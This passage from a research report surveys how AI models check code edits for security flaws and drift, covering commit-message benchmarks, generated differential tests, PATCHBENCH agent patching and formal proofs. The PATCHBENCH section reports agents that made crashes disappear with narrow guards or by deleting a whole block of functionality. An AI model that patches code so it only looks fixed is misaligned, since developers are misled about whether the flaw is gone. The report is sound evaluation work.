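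Pinzger and colleagues object that the contract was derived from the answers. The agent that wrote it saw the vulnerable version, the patched version, the public description of the flaw and the developer's note on the fix, and was instructed to write a contract that the patched code passes and the vulnerable code fails. Wang and Huang reply that the judge never saw the two versions together, and that in practice a contract could come from existing tests, a security policy or a human author.

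The objection to the score is valid. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no fix to learn from, so the 64.4% doesn't measure how many flaws Phoenix would discover. Even the 19.9% depended partly on the fixes, because the first agent had used them to select the relevant lines. The experiment does show how well small models can check a stated requirement, and they still failed on more than a third of the pairs.

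Wang and Huang estimate that about 25 of the 60 vulnerable functions that passed did so because the contract was incomplete. In others, the judge saw that a check existed but not that it was useless. One loop from PHP, for example, tested whether an unsigned integer was at least 0, which is always true. Of the 97 patched functions that failed, 17 had real problems. In one, a developer's comment said that the code still needed to detect a buffer that was too short.

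Contracts may work better for detecting drift than for finding unknown flaws, because with drift a trusted earlier version often exists. An agent could write the contract from that version before anyone edits it, so the agent wouldn't see the faulty revision first. Wang and Huang didn't test this.

### Comparing a change with its description

Developers describe each code change in a short note called a commit message. If the message mentions only a renamed variable but the change also removes a permission check, the mismatch is a warning sign. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six open models detect such mismatches. They used 32,160 accurate messages from open-source projects and 19,967 false ones that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for real code changes.

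On average, the models caught 63.8% of the false messages and accepted 86% of the accurate ones. The paper gives these two rates the other way round, but its own results for each type of false message add up to 63.8%. Averaging those results across the six models gives:

| What was false in the message | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| The name of a file | 73% |
| The component that changed | 69% |
| The action, such as "add" for "remove" | 66% |
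| It added a change that never happened | 66% |
| It left out a significant change | 64% |
| The name of a function | 61% |
| The purpose of the change | 47% |

Purposes were the hardest to check. In one example, a change deleted a line used for debugging in order to fix a bug, but its message falsely claimed that the deletion improved monitoring. The models accepted the message because it described the deletion itself correctly.

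Omitted changes are the closest match to drift, but the benchmark has only 176 of them. It may also be easier than real work, because the researchers kept a false message only if Claude could tell it apart from an accurate one. Newer models would probably do better than these six. Some prompts helped. When Kimi K2 worked through the comparison step by step, it caught 92% of the false messages, up from 85%, but accepted only 78% of the accurate ones, down from 83%.

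This method finds undisclosed changes but can't find harm in a change that somebody described honestly. For example, "Remove the final slash so that the directory listing works" accurately describes the file server edit and its purpose, but the edit still leaves the server open to requests for neighbouring directories.

### Writing tests that expose the difference

Running both versions of the code and comparing their results doesn't depend on anyone's description of the code. Differential fuzzing works this way, but it needs an adapter when a refactoring changes how the code is called. *SemaDiff* avoids this by having GPT-5 write a small Java class that uses the changed code only through functions present in both versions. The model then writes tests of the class that target behaviour the edit might have affected. If any test gives different results on the two versions, the tool reports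 a change.

A change to an Apache library is one example of what such a tool has to find. A function originally copied its data into a new list and returned that list. A tidier version returned a view of the original data instead. Code that only read the list still worked, but adding an item now caused an error, and replacing an item changed the library's own data.

Three people labelled 183 real refactoring changes by hand, and *SemaDiff* compares the tool's results with those of models that were simply asked whether the behaviour had changed. The counts follow from the published rates:

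| Method | Behaviour changes found, of 95 | False alarms, of 88 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated tests | 53 | 0 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 87 | 16 |
| DeepSeek, asked directly | 82 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked directly | 73 | 17 |

Asking GPT-5 directly was more accurate overall, at 87% against 76% for the tests. But each warning from the tests comes with an example that a developer can run, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. We would also expect the tests to raise no false alarms, since a reliable test gives different results only when there is a difference to find. The model could flag suspicious edits for the tests to check, but *SemaDiff* doesn't measure that combination.

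Without the extra class, tests that went through the project's existing code revealed only about 15% of the changes the tool found, often because nothing in the project called the edited function. Some of the 42 changes the tool missed or couldn't test may not be serious, because the researchers counted any added feature as a change of behaviour.

### Comparing a patch with a reference repair

A security patch is supposed to change behaviour, so a difference from the old version doesn't prove it wrong. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compare each patch with a repair they had prepared and checked by hand. The benchmark has 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. An agent receives the project, a crash report and one input that causes the crash.

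Many earlier benchmarks accepted any patch that stopped one particular input from crashing the program. PatchBench adds two requirements. First, other inputs that trigger the same flaw, generated by fuzzing, must no longer cause memory errors. Second, on harmless inputs, the patched program must produce the same output as the reference repair, cause no new memory errors and pass the project's tests.

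| Agent | Original crash gone | All related crashes gone | Normal behaviour correct | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

These three agents differ very little on the original crash, although one solves far fewer tasks than the others. Giving the agents up to five times the budget raised the share of solved tasks by only about two percentage points.

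About half of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller checks had added a narrow guard near the crash. Other patches caused drift. In a library that reads 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop to stop it writing outside its memory, but the new loop returned a different number of faces. An agent called Buttercup prevented a crash in a network tool by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

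If the benchmark did not compare outputs, the average agent's solved rate would be 8.1 points higher. Shen and colleagues inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none had properly fixed the flaw.

The tasks are harder than usual because the researchers chose flaws whose proper fix is away from where the program crashes. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed the checks still left the underlying fault partly in place. The larger obstacle in practice is that a developer who already had a reference repair wouldn't need the agent. Without a reference repair, the developer can compare the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs, but must then decide which differences the fix was meant to cause.

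### What a proof guarantees

All of these tests sample the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover every one. Let A(x) mean that x is a permitted input, and let S(x, y) mean that the specification accepts y as the output for x. A proof that program Q meets its specification establishes that

for every x, if A(x) then S(x, Q(x))

A person or a model writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the author.

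A proof guarantees only that the code meets its specification. Suppose the file server's specification requires every served file to have a path beginning with `/srv/files`. The faulty revision satisfies this, so a valid proof would certify the revision despite the hole. A better specification requires every served file to lie inside the published directory. This excludes the faulty revision but still allows a server that rejects every request. A third version would also require the server to return any published file that a user requests.

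Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately leave a gap of the second kind in their specification for SymPy's derangements, because the specification only had to separate the faulty code from the fix. It requires every list the function accepts to be a derangement, but it doesn't require the function to accept any. They also warn about specifications that are true of every program. For example, if no input satisfies A(x), the formula holds whatever Q does.

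The proof may also describe a simplified version of the program. If it treats integers as unlimited, it won't cover integer overflow in a C program. If S mentions only outputs, the proof doesn't cover timing, so the password check that stops at the first wrong character would pass.

For drift, the earlier version can serve as the specification. The proof then shows that P(x) = Q(x) for every permitted x.

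Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite, because it states the intended property instead of implying it through examples. Their specifications for six real bugs had a median length of 28 lines. Writing the proofs was the harder part for models in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks and proved only 29 of them correct. Another 113 passed their tests, but the model produced neither a proof nor a counterexample within 50 attempts at each. The researchers think most of these were probably correct.

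Newer models are much better at detecting semantic drift, as GPT-6.1-Sol's equivalence proofs showed, but those proofs were about small programs. Proofs about large projects with many files and simultaneous operations need much more groundwork.

### Why models find real flaws but fail the pair test

Models have found many serious flaws in widely used software during 2026, which seems inconsistent with their low pair scores. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April so that they could secure their own code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

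A surge in spending may explain part of this rise, since Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at showing that an attacker could exploit a known flaw, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. The company AISLE reported that cheaper models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had presented. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE's follow-up rediscovered only one of the two best-known examples, and that its tests didn't require a working demonstration.

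Users report different results with Mythos. Mozilla judged it to be as good as elite security researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, got one minor vulnerability and four false positives. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30% across its products with Mythos and two other models, and the rate fell as the company taught the models about its systems.

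These successes are compatible with the low pair scores because the tasks differ. A pair test requires a verdict on every function and penalises each false alarm, whereas a team searching for flaws needs only some correct suspicions and a way to confirm them. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 300 are vulnerable, and a model flags vulnerable and harmless functions at the rates SBVUL reached with Opus 5.5. It flags about 280 vulnerable functions and 5,240 harmless ones, so most of its reports are false alarms. Now suppose an agent tries to demonstrate each suspected flaw in a test copy of the software. If it succeeds for half of the 280 vulnerable functions and none of the harmless ones, the developers receive 140 confirmed reports, even though the model misjudged more than half of the harmless functions.

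Some users saw few false positives from Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the model's skill at demonstrating flaws, since this let it check its own suspicions. CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in the review, tests this skill using vulnerable and patched versions of programs. The model receives a description of a past flaw and has to find an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially solved, but the models in the pair tests had no such description to start from.

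Repetition also helps more when a model is searching for flaws than when it is making a yes-or-no judgment. If one attempt has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. Asking 20 times whether a function is safe helps much less if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Demonstrating a flaw doesn't establish how much it matters. Axios reports that the security company XBOW found that Mythos was too literal and sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. A failed demonstration doesn't show that code is safe either, and nobody knows how many flaws the searches missed. A reviewer deciding whether to accept an edit needs information about that edit, not just a list of confirmed flaws elsewhere in the project.
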